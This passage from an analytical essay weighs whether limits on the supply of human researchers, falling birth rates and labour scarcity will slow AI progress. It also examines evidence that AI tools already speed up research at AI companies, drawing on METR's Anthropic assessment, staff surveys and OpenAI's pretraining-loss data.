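Conference attendance is closer to a count of people. In 2025, the main AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had a total attendance of 101,120, including 26,380 at NeurIPS, the largest. But someone who goes to four conferences counts four times. Online attendance also distorts the trend. Attendance at ICML, another large conference, spiked in 2021, when it was held online.

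A more basic problem is that most people who write papers do not build leading models. Universities produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies about 11 percent. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, companies built 87 and universities one. If companies hire the people who used to write papers, the number of people building leading models could double while the number of papers stagnates. Those researchers would publish less after moving, since companies already keep many details of their best models secret.

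From now on, publication counts will be an even less reliable measure of the number of researchers, because AI can help write the papers. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and described the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions across all the sciences it covers had roughly doubled in two years, while the number of scientists certainly had not.

None of these measures counts frontier researchers directly. Staff counts probably overstate their growth and publication counts probably understate it, so their number could be doubling anywhere from every seven months to every eleven years. Todd's estimate of one to three years is a reasonable guess within that range. Even doubling every three years is fast by historical standards. The research effort behind computer chips doubled only about every ten years, which is one reason the chip industry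 could sustain that growth for decades.

### How many doublings are left

When the recruits run out depends on how many researchers work at the frontier now, how often their number has to double, and how many others could join them. The current number of frontier researchers is not public. On the figures above, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ about 16,000 people. Suppose all other frontier developers, such as Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories, employ another 16,000 between them, and one in three of the combined staff does research in the broad sense. That makes roughly 10,000 researchers.

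Data reported by Stanford HAI are a starting point for estimating how many people could join them. The data come from the company Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors outside China by their visible work, such as research and new models. The 21 countries listed had about 523,000 of these people in 2025, including 220,520 in the United States. About 42 percent of those in the United States, or 93,000 people, had a doctorate. An upper limit is the number of researchers in all subjects, which Jones puts at just under 10 million worldwide.

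The number of doublings available is

doublings = log2(people who could do the work ÷ people who do it now)

The table starts from 10,000 researchers. The last three columns show how many years the supply would last if the workforce doubled every one, two or three years.

| Who could be recruited | People | Doublings | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten AI authors and inventors outside China | 52,000 | 2.4 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
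| Those in the United States with a doctorate | 93,000 | 3.2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| All AI authors and inventors outside China | 523,000 | 5.7 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| All researchers in every subject | 10 million | 10.0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Todd's date of the early 2030s fits several of these cases. It is about right if the companies can recruit one in ten AI authors and inventors and need to double their staff every two years, or if they can recruit all of them but need to double every year. If they can recruit half and need to double every two years, the supply lasts until about 2036.

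The date depends little on the size of the pool or the starting number of researchers. Making the pool ten times larger adds only 3.3 doublings, so Todd's date could be roughly right even if his estimate of the number of able people is far off. Starting with 20,000 frontier researchers instead of 10,000 removes one doubling, and starting with 5,000 adds one. Including China would add at most one doubling, unless it has more AI authors and inventors than all the other countries combined.

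New graduates would not delay the shortage much either, although their number depends on enrollment and migration. If the pool of 523,000 grew by 6.3 percent a year, as publications did, a workforce that doubled every two years would exhaust it after about 14 years instead of 11.

The doubling time matters far more, and it is the hardest number to establish. Raising it from one year to three triples every figure in the table. If research staff only needed to double every eight years, as publications do, the 523,000 would last 46 years.

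In practice, growth would slow well before frontier laboratories had hired every candidate. Many candidates would rather stay at a university or in their own country, and many would turn out not to be good at the work. Hiring some of the others would also end useful work they do now. For example, a professor who joins a company adds to the frontier workforce, but stops publishing ideas that every laboratory can use and stops training students whom companies would like to hire in five years.

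### Whether high pay can widen the pool

One reply to Todd is that the supply of researchers is not fixed, because physicists, mathematicians and software engineers will retrain if AI companies pay enough. They would not need to spend years on a doctorate, since more than half of American AI authors and inventors do not have one.

The pay is high. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff and spent £258 million on them, mostly on salaries and share awards. Someone who earns a tenth as much in physics or finance has an obvious reason to switch. But the £2.3 million average includes share awards, whose cost depends on how the company values its shares, and 110 people in one country may not be typical.

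Such pay is also evidence for Todd's view, because companies would not offer it if suitable people were easy to find. Some of it only moves researchers between laboratories. When OpenAI hires someone from Google DeepMind, its staff grows but the frontier workforce stays the same size. Higher pay helps the field only when it attracts people from outside or keeps those who would otherwise leave.

Companies would struggle to pay a much larger workforce this much. At £2.3 million each, 50,000 researchers would cost £115 billion a year, more than the roughly $100 billion of annualized revenue that 80,000 Hours gives for the leading AI companies. Their revenue has more than tripled each year, so they might afford this before long, and share awards do not use up cash. Less famous recruits would presumably also cost less. But if the companies had to rely on pay alone, each doubling of the workforce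 would cost at least twice as much as the one before.

High pay would most likely draw in people from neighbouring subjects, extending the pool of recruits by a row or two in the table. Widening the pool from all AI authors and inventors to all researchers would allow a little over four more doublings. That is just over four more years of growth if the workforce doubles every year, and almost thirteen if it doubles every three years.

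### Whether the number of researchers matters

Another reply is that a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, so the size of the workforce hardly matters. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company with fewer staff than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, reproduced many of the results of OpenAI's first reasoning model within months of that model's release. But reproducing a result is easier than achieving it first, because the follower already knows it can be done.

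Progress has not sped up in proportion to staff, either. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. 80,000 Hours reports that this length doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. Between 2021 and 2026, OpenAI's staff grew about fifteenfold, while progress by this measure became less than twice as fast, even with much more compute.

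As with chips, the staff counts fit two explanations. Ideas may have become harder to find, in which case progress will suffer when the workforce stops growing. Or the extra people may have added little, here perhaps because many of them did not do research, in which case the companies could stop hiring without losing much.

The extra people may also have been less able than the first ones. Suppose a field starts with 10,000 researchers and hires the best people first, so that those who join in each doubling are half as productive as those who joined before them. The next 10,000 contribute as much as 5,000 of the originals, and so do the 20,000 after them and the 40,000 after those. After three doublings, the field has 80,000 researchers who together do the work of 25,000 of the originals. In this invented example, headcount grows exponentially while useful research labour grows only linearly.

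If exceptional people matter most, recruitment would become a poor way to sustain progress well before the candidates ran out. The companies may already employ a large share of these people, and hiring cannot double their number every two years. But their number has probably not been doubling that fast so far, and AI has still advanced quickly. Either their output has grown because they have more compute and more colleagues to carry out their ideas, or ideas in AI are not getting harder to find as fast as Todd's argument requires.

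## The case that scarce labour speeds technology up

Some economists expect a shortage of people to speed technology up, not slow it down as Jones, Hanson and Todd expect. When young workers are scarce, their wages rise, and a machine that does their work saves a firm more money. Firms then buy more machines, inventors earn more by designing them, and more invention goes into automation. If this effect is strong enough, low birth rates could hasten AI instead of delaying it.

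In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), the economist Daron Acemoglu traces this idea to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that inventors try to economize on whatever has become expensive. The historian H. J. Habakkuk later used it to explain why American manufacturers, who had fewer workers available, mechanized faster than British ones in the 19th century. Robert Allen applied it to the Industrial Revolution, noting that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where it saved its owner less money.

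But scarce labour can hold technology back. A smaller workforce has fewer people to use a new machine, and high wages reduce the profits that would pay for it. In most standard growth models, these effects outweigh the ones that speed technology up.

### When scarcity helps and when it hurts

Acemoglu argues that scarce labour encourages strongly labour-saving technology, in which an advance reduces what one more worker would add to output. Scarcity discourages strongly labour-complementary technology, in which an advance increases what one more worker would add. For example, once a factory has a welding robot, another human welder adds little, so the robot sells best where welders are hard to find. A better hand tool makes each welder more productive, so its inventor earns most where there are many welders.

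One of Acemoglu's examples shows how a smaller workforce can even produce more. With the amounts of capital and land fixed at 1, output is proportional to

3 × (θ + (1 − θ) × L^(1/3))

L is the number of workers, and θ (theta) measures how far machines have taken over their tasks. Another worker adds (1 − θ) × L^(−2/3) to output, which falls as θ rises, so the technology is labour-saving. Designing the machines costs 1.5 × θ², and the developer earns most by choosing θ = 1 − L^(1/3). With L at 1/64, θ is 0.75 and the wage is 4. If the workforce shrinks by almost half, to 1/125, θ rises to 0.80 and the wage to 5. Output, before subtracting the cost of the new machines, grows by about 3 percent. It can grow because the developer pays the whole cost of a better machine but collects only part of the benefit, and so had been investing too little.

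Technology does not always respond this strongly. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, give a formula for the overall effect:

percentage change in output = s × (1 − a ÷ b) × percentage change in young workers

Here **s** is the share of income that goes to young workers, **a** is how strongly automation reduces the value of another young worker, and **b** is how quickly the gains from further automation diminish. Suppose **s** is 0.6 and the number of young workers falls by 10 percent. Output falls by 6 percent if **a** is zero and by 3 percent if **a** is half of **b**. It stays the same if **a** equals **b**, and rises only if **a** is larger than **b**.

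Theory alone cannot settle which case applies. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, the one economists use most often, better technology always makes another worker more valuable, so scarce labour always slows technology down. Acemoglu also warned in 2010 that the answer may change over time. Technology may have been labour-saving during the Industrial Revolution but may not be today.

### Birth rates and later growth

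Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott tested the idea on seven decades of data. They compared each country's births per 100 people in 1950 with its economic growth from 1970, when those babies were reaching working age, to 2020. They used births rather than the size of the workforce because workers move to places that are already doing well, whereas parents in 1950 could hardly have known how their country would grow after 1970. They held constant each country's initial income and its numbers of younger and older adults, then did the same for American commuting zones, areas in which most residents both live and work.

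The table shows the effect of a birth rate lower by one birth per 100 people. Small changes in log points are close to percentages, but 26.8 log points is about 31 percent.

| Growth from 1970 to 2020 in | Effect, in log points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per adult aged 20 to 70, countries | +26.8 | 11.3 |
| Total GDP, countries | +0.6 | 13.0 |
| Average wage, US commuting zones | +7.6 | 1.6 |
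| Total earnings, US commuting zones | +6.1 | 5.8 |

Countries with fewer births ended up with fewer workers but, within the precision of these estimates, about the same total output. The timing also fits, since birth rates have no visible effect on income until the children reach 20, and the effect then grows for decades. In the paper's main regression table, the effect is 23 log points, which would account for about three quarters of the difference in growth between the United States and Mexico since 1970.

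The international result is fragile, however. Also controlling for schooling, urbanization and continent shrinks the 23 log points to 4, with a standard error of 12. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, considers this a warning sign. If measured differences between countries explain most of the effect, omitted ones, such as the quality of institutions, might explain the rest. Smith also objects to the claim that low birth rates had no negative impact on total GDP. With a standard error of 13, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 22 percent to a gain of about 30 percent.

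The American result is more robust. For births in 1940 and wages from 1960 to 2020, the effect is 15 log points (standard error 4), and it is still 7 (standard error 2) after all the controls. Smith attributes it instead to coastal cities such as Boston and San Francisco, which had low birth rates in 1940 and after 1970 attracted talented people and the industries that employ them. Wages there would have risen faster even if no firm had automated for lack of workers. The paper adjusts wages for education, but a degree is a poor measure of talent. The effect also survives when each area is allowed its own long-run trend, which answers part of Smith's objection but does not rule out a clustering of talent that sped up midway through the period.

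### Whether technology made up for the missing workers

If automation explains these results, technology must have improved enough to replace what the missing workers would have produced. Fifty years after a one-point fall in the birth rate, a country's working-age population is about 16 log points smaller. Labour earns about 60 percent of income, so the direct loss of output is about 9.6 log points. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that productivity rises by about 15 log points, more than enough to offset this loss. But they calculate productivity as the growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, so it also includes every other cause of growth. For American industries, their productivity estimates are too noisy to show any effect.

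Patents are more direct evidence, since they show what people were inventing. After 1990, the share of patents in computing and communication rose about 10 percentage points more in countries with a one-point lower birth rate, with a standard error of 4. For automation patents, the difference was 7 points with a standard error of 9, so the result is weakest for the category closest to the theory. The paper acknowledges that not all computing patents save labour, and that firms may respond mainly by installing machines someone else invented, which patents would miss.

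The authors considered four other explanations:

- **More capital per worker.** In the standard model, a smaller workforce has more machines per person, which raises income per worker. But total output and investment should then fall, and the authors find that countries' capital stocks grew.
- **More women in paid work.** Women's employment did not rise more in places with lower birth rates.
- **Better education.** In American areas with lower birth rates, the share of young adults with a degree rose by about 2 percentage points. That would raise wages by about 1.5 log points, a small part of the total. Across countries, schooling moved in the wrong direction.
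- **A faster move from farming to industry.** The effects were small or inconsistent.

Data on robots support the theory better than the patents do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, studied 60 countries from 1993 to 2014 and measured ageing by the ratio of people over 55 to those aged 21 to 55. In countries where this ratio rose by 10 percentage points more, firms added 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers. The average increase was about 3. Ageing alone explained about 35 percent of the differences in robot adoption between countries. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers and Germany had 17.1. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the difference in adoption would be half as large if the United States were ageing like Germany.

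Industries that depended most on younger and middle-aged workers responded most to ageing, which also fits the theory. Current and expected ageing predicted robot adoption but past ageing did not, as one would expect if firms plan ahead for a machine that lasts about 12 years. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such effect on computers. They take this as support for their theory, because they class computers among technologies that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. The result is less encouraging for extending the theory to AI, which is software and mostly does office work.

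### Fewer young people or fewer people

A low birth rate makes a population both smaller and older. To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and colleagues used deaths in the Second World War. Military deaths left a country older as well as smaller because most of the soldiers killed were young men, while civilian deaths were spread more evenly across ages.

Across 31 countries, losing 1 percent of the 1935 population to military deaths was associated with income per person 9.1 log points higher in 1985 (standard error 3.7). Losing the same share to civilian deaths was associated with income 3.6 log points lower (standard error 2.7). The study that reports these estimates concludes that a shortage of young workers, rather than a small population as such, drives technology. It cites a similar finding by Bergeaud and colleagues that French regions which lost more soldiers in the First World War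 later patented more labour-saving inventions.

Thirty-one countries are a small sample, and whether a country lost soldiers or civilians depended on occupation, bombing and alliances, all of which may have affected its economy in other ways. If the result is right, it is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that a smaller population lowers income if its age structure stays the same. When fertility stays low for long enough, a population's age structure settles while its size continues to fall. The benefit from young workers becoming scarcer would then fade, but the loss of income from having fewer people would keep growing.

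### Fewer workers are also fewer customers

Smith's most general objection is that fewer people means fewer customers, and a firm invests in robots only if it expects to sell what they produce. He compares births with immigration, which typically has almost no effect on wages because immigrants increase the demand for labour as well as its supply. Market size also affects what people invent. Smith cites a 2004 paper by Acemoglu himself and Joshua Linn, which found that drug companies develop more new medicines when the number of potential buyers grows.

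This objection is strong if the whole world's population shrinks, but weaker if only one country's does. A German carmaker can sell its cars in America or China, so it can run short of German workers without running short of customers. If every country's population shrinks together, exports can't make up for the customers lost at home. But every country would then want labour-saving machines, so the market for them could grow even while other markets shrank.

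Smith also sees a contradiction with Acemoglu's earlier finding that robots reduced American wages and his prediction of small productivity gains from AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model resolves part of the contradiction. If firms automate because their own workers have become scarce, wages have already risen, and automation does not push them below their original level. But robots that become cheap because of ageing in Germany or Japan can still reduce wages in a country with plenty of workers. The model does not explain why AI would compensate for a shortage of workers if its effect on productivity is as small as Acemoglu predicted.

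### Studies that find ageing slows growth

Other economists have found in similar data that ageing slows growth. Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) compared American states from 1980 to 2010 and estimated that a 10 percent rise in the share of people aged 60 and over reduced income per person by about 5.5 percent over a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result and then removed the controls for each state's mix of industries. The effect fell to 0.3 percent, with a standard error of 2.5. When they kept those controls but left out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, D.C., the effect was 3.5 percent and no longer statistically significant.

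That is a fair criticism, but it also applies to their own work. Their international result is no longer significant when they add controls, just as the result for American states is no longer significant when they remove controls. Their American result is harder to dismiss because it holds when they add the same industry controls, although it shrinks from 11 to 7 log points.

Acemoglu and colleagues' reply to Hayashi (2025) is less convincing. Hayashi studied 52 countries that already had low fertility and long lives, and found that those with more older people relative to younger ones grew more slowly from 1990 to 2020. When Acemoglu and colleagues related growth to the change in this ratio instead of its level, the effect disappeared. But Hayashi's argument is about the level. Hayashi reasons that young people do much of the research, so their number should affect how fast technology improves,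 as in the idea production function. A test that uses only changes in the age ratio could miss such an effect.

Aksoy and colleagues (2019) also found slower growth with low fertility in rich countries from 1970 to 2014. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that such studies usually cover shorter periods than their own and do not focus on birth rates. In an earlier paper, summarized in Equitable Growth's *Demographics, robots, and global economic growth*, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no sign that ageing slows growth and some sign that it speeds growth up. The positive link was weaker among rich countries, which matters for AI because most leading AI companies are there.

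### What comparisons between countries cannot detect

Even a perfect comparison between countries would not show what happens when the whole world has fewer inventors. The method behind the estimates in the table removes whatever affects all countries equally in a given period. Suppose falling births had reduced the world's supply of new ideas and so cut growth by one percentage point a year in every country. Countries with low birth rates would still have grown faster than the others by the same margin, and the estimates would not change.

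Acemoglu and Restrepo nevertheless write that their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. That goes too far, because in Jones's model every country can use ideas from elsewhere. South Korea, for example, can respond to a shortage of workers by installing machines that depend on German engineering and American software. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's own data, ageing countries export their automation technology to the rest of the world. If every country were short of inventors, none could make up for the shortage by importing technology.

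The past may also be a poor guide because birth rates have never been this low. Smith quotes Fernández-Villaverde, who calculates that a population with 1.56 children per woman would shrink to about 40 percent of its size after a century, and one with 0.75 to about 3.5 percent. Most of the variation in the data comes from countries with far higher birth rates than either. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the coming changes lie outside the range of their evidence. In China, according to MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), the working-age population will probably fall from a peak of 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100. China already leads the world in adopting robots, but no country has ever had to offset a decline of that size with automation.

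### What this means for investment in AI

Scarce labour affects AI companies mainly by raising demand for their products. The fewer young workers there are, the more an employer will pay for software that can do their work, and the more investors will spend on developing it. AI companies sell worldwide, so a shortage in Japan or Italy can help finance research in California. Firms may also respond to an expected shortage before it arrives, as they did with robots.

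The effect is probably small compared with the other drivers of AI investment. By the paper's estimate, a one-point fall in the birth rate, which is very large, raises income per adult by about half a percentage point a year over fifty years. AI companies' revenue is growing far faster than that. Their investors are responding to what the models can do, and a slow rise in wages hardly affects their decisions. The effect could matter more over several decades, particularly if AI progresses slowly.

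More money also helps little if the scarce workers are the researchers themselves. A firm short of welders can hire engineers to build a welding robot, but a firm short of AI researchers would need those same researchers to automate their work. A general shortage of young workers makes this worse, because AI companies then have to outbid other employers for talented graduates.

Acemoglu's condition also applies to research. A shortage of researchers lowers the value of labour-complementary AI tools, such as those that help a researcher run more experiments, but raises the value of labour-saving AI systems that do the research alone. The high salaries AI companies now pay already give them a strong incentive to build such a system, so whether they manage it in time depends much more on how hard it is than on how scarce researchers become.

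## The case that AI will replace the missing researchers in time

If AI does a growing share of AI research, the number of people doing it matters less. A company that cannot find another thousand researchers could instead run more copies of its models, which don't take decades to raise and educate. On this view, neither Todd's shortage of recruits nor Hanson's peak in population would delay AGI by much, because AI would take over most of the research before people became scarce.

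### How AI uplift makes up for missing people

AI uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a human researcher gets done. A researcher who gets twice as much done counts as two, so the R in the idea production function becomes

effective researchers = people × uplift

If the workforce shrinks by 30 percent, an uplift of 1.43 makes up for the loss, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. Offsetting the loss of half the workforce requires an uplift of 2, and offsetting the loss of nine tenths requires an uplift of 10.

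A smaller productivity gain may be enough if AI makes researchers faster at everything. Extra researchers duplicate and obstruct each other's work, but making existing researchers faster does not add to this problem. With λ at 0.5, losing 30 percent of researchers slows progress by only 16 percent, and making the remaining researchers 1.2 times as fast at everything would restore the original pace.

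It is harder to replace growth that a field has come to depend on. In Todd's argument, the workforce has to keep doubling. If it used to double every two years and hiring stopped, uplift would have to double every two years. An uplift of 10 equals 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years of such hiring, and after that progress would slow unless the tools had kept improving. Offsetting the population decline that worries Jones would require much slower gains. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, uplift has to rise by only about 1 percent a year to keep the effective number constant.

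### Why automating some of the work gives less

Suppose a researcher spends 60 percent of the week writing code and running experiments, and 40 percent choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Every project needs both kinds of work in those proportions. If AI makes the first kind ten times as fast, a project that used to take 100 hours takes 6 + 40 = 46, which is an uplift of about 2.2. If AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 40 hours, so uplift could never exceed 2.5. In general,

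uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ v)

where **s** is the share of the work that AI speeds up and **v** is how many times faster it makes that share.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Uplift if AI makes it ten times faster | Uplift if AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 100 |

To offset the loss of 30 percent of the workforce, AI has to take over 30 percent of the work completely. The last few tasks matter most, because raising AI's share of the work from 60 to 90 percent increases the maximum uplift from 2.5 times to 10 times, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent increases the maximum to 100 times. Uplift can therefore stay modest for years while AI gets better at most of the job, and then rise sharply.

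However, researchers can change their mix of work. When experiments take less effort, they can run ten instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If this easier work can replace scarce judgment as readily as in a Cobb-Douglas function, the same tenfold speed-up gives an uplift of 10^0.6, or about 4, and the uplift has no upper limit as the speed-up grows. The actual uplift is probably between 2.2 and 4.

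AI can also create new work for people. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents wrote more code but companies did not ship more software, because people still had to review all the code.

### What AI companies' staff report

Most estimates of uplift concern programming, the part of AI research that AI does best. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give Kokotajlo's median estimate in August as 2. He arrived at it by weighing sources that disagree widely:

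- An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.
- In an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, the geometric mean of the answers was 4.
- The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for all the labour that goes into AI research, not just programming.

METR's figures would not make up for losing 30 percent of the workforce, but the other two would. If programming is half of the work and the rest gets no faster, doubling the speed of programming makes the work as a whole only 1.33 times as fast, which falls just short of making up for the loss.

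*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. These reports are weak evidence because people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may count work they would never have bothered to do by hand. The answers from April and November also may not be comparable, so uplift has not necessarily tripled in half a year.

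### What METR found at Anthropic

Another method is to measure how fast a company's models improve and use that to estimate the labour behind the improvement. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

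Both numbers are uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check why METR credits AI with so much of the acceleration.

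In a document published in August, Anthropic also said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version was worded less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

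Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that progress can double only if AI speeds up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
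3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months of it the necessary uplift is higher still, perhaps about 10.

Cotra calls this figure very uncertain. An uplift of 10 means every researcher does ten days' work in one day, which Cotra thinks is worth more than any number of new employees.

The AI Futures Project instead estimates how much AI has sped up overall progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8) from METR's figures. They stress that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

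Even a more cautious estimate leaves enough uplift to replace many researchers. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the speedup, the square-root rule gives an uplift of about 1.7, still above 1.43. At METR's lowest figure of 1.1, the uplift is only about 1.2, which is below 1.43.

The strongest doubt is whether coding agents caused the speed-up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Coding agents were not good enough at the time to explain that change. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method later.

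METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI only at present, and its reasons are redacted. The public evidence that Anthropic has sped up is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that AI labour is the cause is weak.

Conversely, a company's pace could stay steady even if the uplift from AI were large, because the AI might be replacing missing researchers one for one.

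### How much of OpenAI's acceleration AI could explain

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first and longest-established stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

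*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. It reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast.

AI labour can probably explain less than half of the extra fall in loss. Cotra's square-root rule roughly estimates how much faster algorithms would improve for a given uplift, and so how much of that fall AI could have caused.

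| Uplift of research labour | Basis | Algorithmic progress | Share of the extra fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate | 1.3 times as fast | 5% |
| 4 | Anthropic survey, April | 2 times as fast | 16% |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, November | 3.5 times as fast | 40% |

These shares are generous because they are based on the assumption that the entire earlier fall in loss came from better algorithms and none from more compute. They are also based on the assumption that OpenAI's staff benefit from AI as much as Anthropic's. Uplift would have to be about 50 to explain the whole acceleration.

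The timing also fits badly, because the break comes in February 2026 and the models released around then came from research done in the preceding months or years, when AI tools were less capable. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer, offers a simpler explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and released a model that its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had plenty of unused compute for larger training runs.

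If gw is right, the factor of seven comes from comparing a catch-up with an unusually slow period. Loss has fallen by an average of about 0.047 a year over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, and the recent pace is only 3.3 times that. AI may still have helped OpenAI catch up, especially with the later models.

Better data could also have lowered the loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI tests its models on code, so more or better code in the training data might lower this particular loss a great deal.

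A sevenfold acceleration in loss also does not mean that AI is becoming capable seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Two broad indices of capability show no such break in trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. As a possible explanation, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

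### An explosion or an empty planet

These figures cover a year or two, whereas population decline lasts for generations. GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the transcript of a webinar from around 2020, covers the longer run. In it, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University explains how AI could make growth explode, and Charles Jones, who developed the Empty Planet model, explains how a shrinking population could end growth. The two had written a paper on AI and growth together, and they were comparing two forces more than defending rival forecasts.

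Benjamin Jones treats AI as the latest step in a long history of automation. When machines take over a task, such as harvesting sugar beets, it becomes so cheap that it soon makes up only a small part of the economy. Spending shifts to tasks that remain hard to improve, and those tasks limit growth. In one simulation, machines take over almost every task within five centuries, yet growth never speeds up. Similarly, computers have improved exponentially for decades without making the economy as a whole grow faster.

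The result changes if machines can do all of the research. The idea production function then contains no people:

growth rate of A = K × A^φ

K is the amount of machinery doing research, and φ (phi) equals −β from the earlier equation. If φ is above zero, each advance makes the next one come faster, and technology in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. If φ is below zero, as it is when ideas get harder to find, the feedback fades. Benjamin Jones compares AI to better fishermen, who cannot catch much in a pond that is running out of fish. Phil Trammell, an economist who commented on the talks, replied that machines able to do every research task could still raise growth once, even if φ is negative.

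Charles Jones agreed that AI might invalidate his own model's premise that only people can produce ideas. For him, the interesting question was whether AI would arrive soon enough to avoid the Empty Planet.

A small extension of his equation shows why the timing could matter. Suppose that whenever technology improves by 1 percent, uplift rises by **m** percent. With λ at 1,

growth rate of A = α × R × A^(m − β)

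If m is smaller than β, AI raises the ceiling on technology but does not remove it. If m is larger, progress feeds on itself, but it also has to outpace the loss of researchers. With researchers declining at a rate η, growth accelerates only if

growth rate of A > η ÷ (m − β)

If m exceeds β by 1 and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, the outcome depends on how fast technology is still improving when AI reaches this point. If it is improving by 2 percent a year, growth accelerates without limit. If growth has already slowed to 0.5 percent, AI arrives too late, and technology levels off at twice the level it had when AI reached this point.

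By Todd's figures, algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold every two years. At that rate, AI research itself would meet this condition despite a 1 percent annual loss of researchers if m exceeded β by only about 0.01. It is much harder to tell whether m exceeds β at all, and nobody has measured m.

The other commentator, Rachael Ngai of the London School of Economics, doubted that AI could replace human researchers soon. Ngai noted that AI systems could recognize Zumba dancing in a video but identified a person drinking coffee less than 10 percent of the time, a figure that had hardly improved in a decade. Ngai also pointed out that improving AI still took more and more researchers and students. The first argument is out of date, but the second, which is essentially Todd's, holds as long as people do most of the work of improving AI.

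Trammell combined the two papers and concluded, more hopefully, that more research funding or slightly higher birth rates could raise the level at which technology stagnates, even if they don't prevent stagnation. If that level is high enough to build AI that can do research alone, AI can continue the research from there.

### How many researchers can work at once

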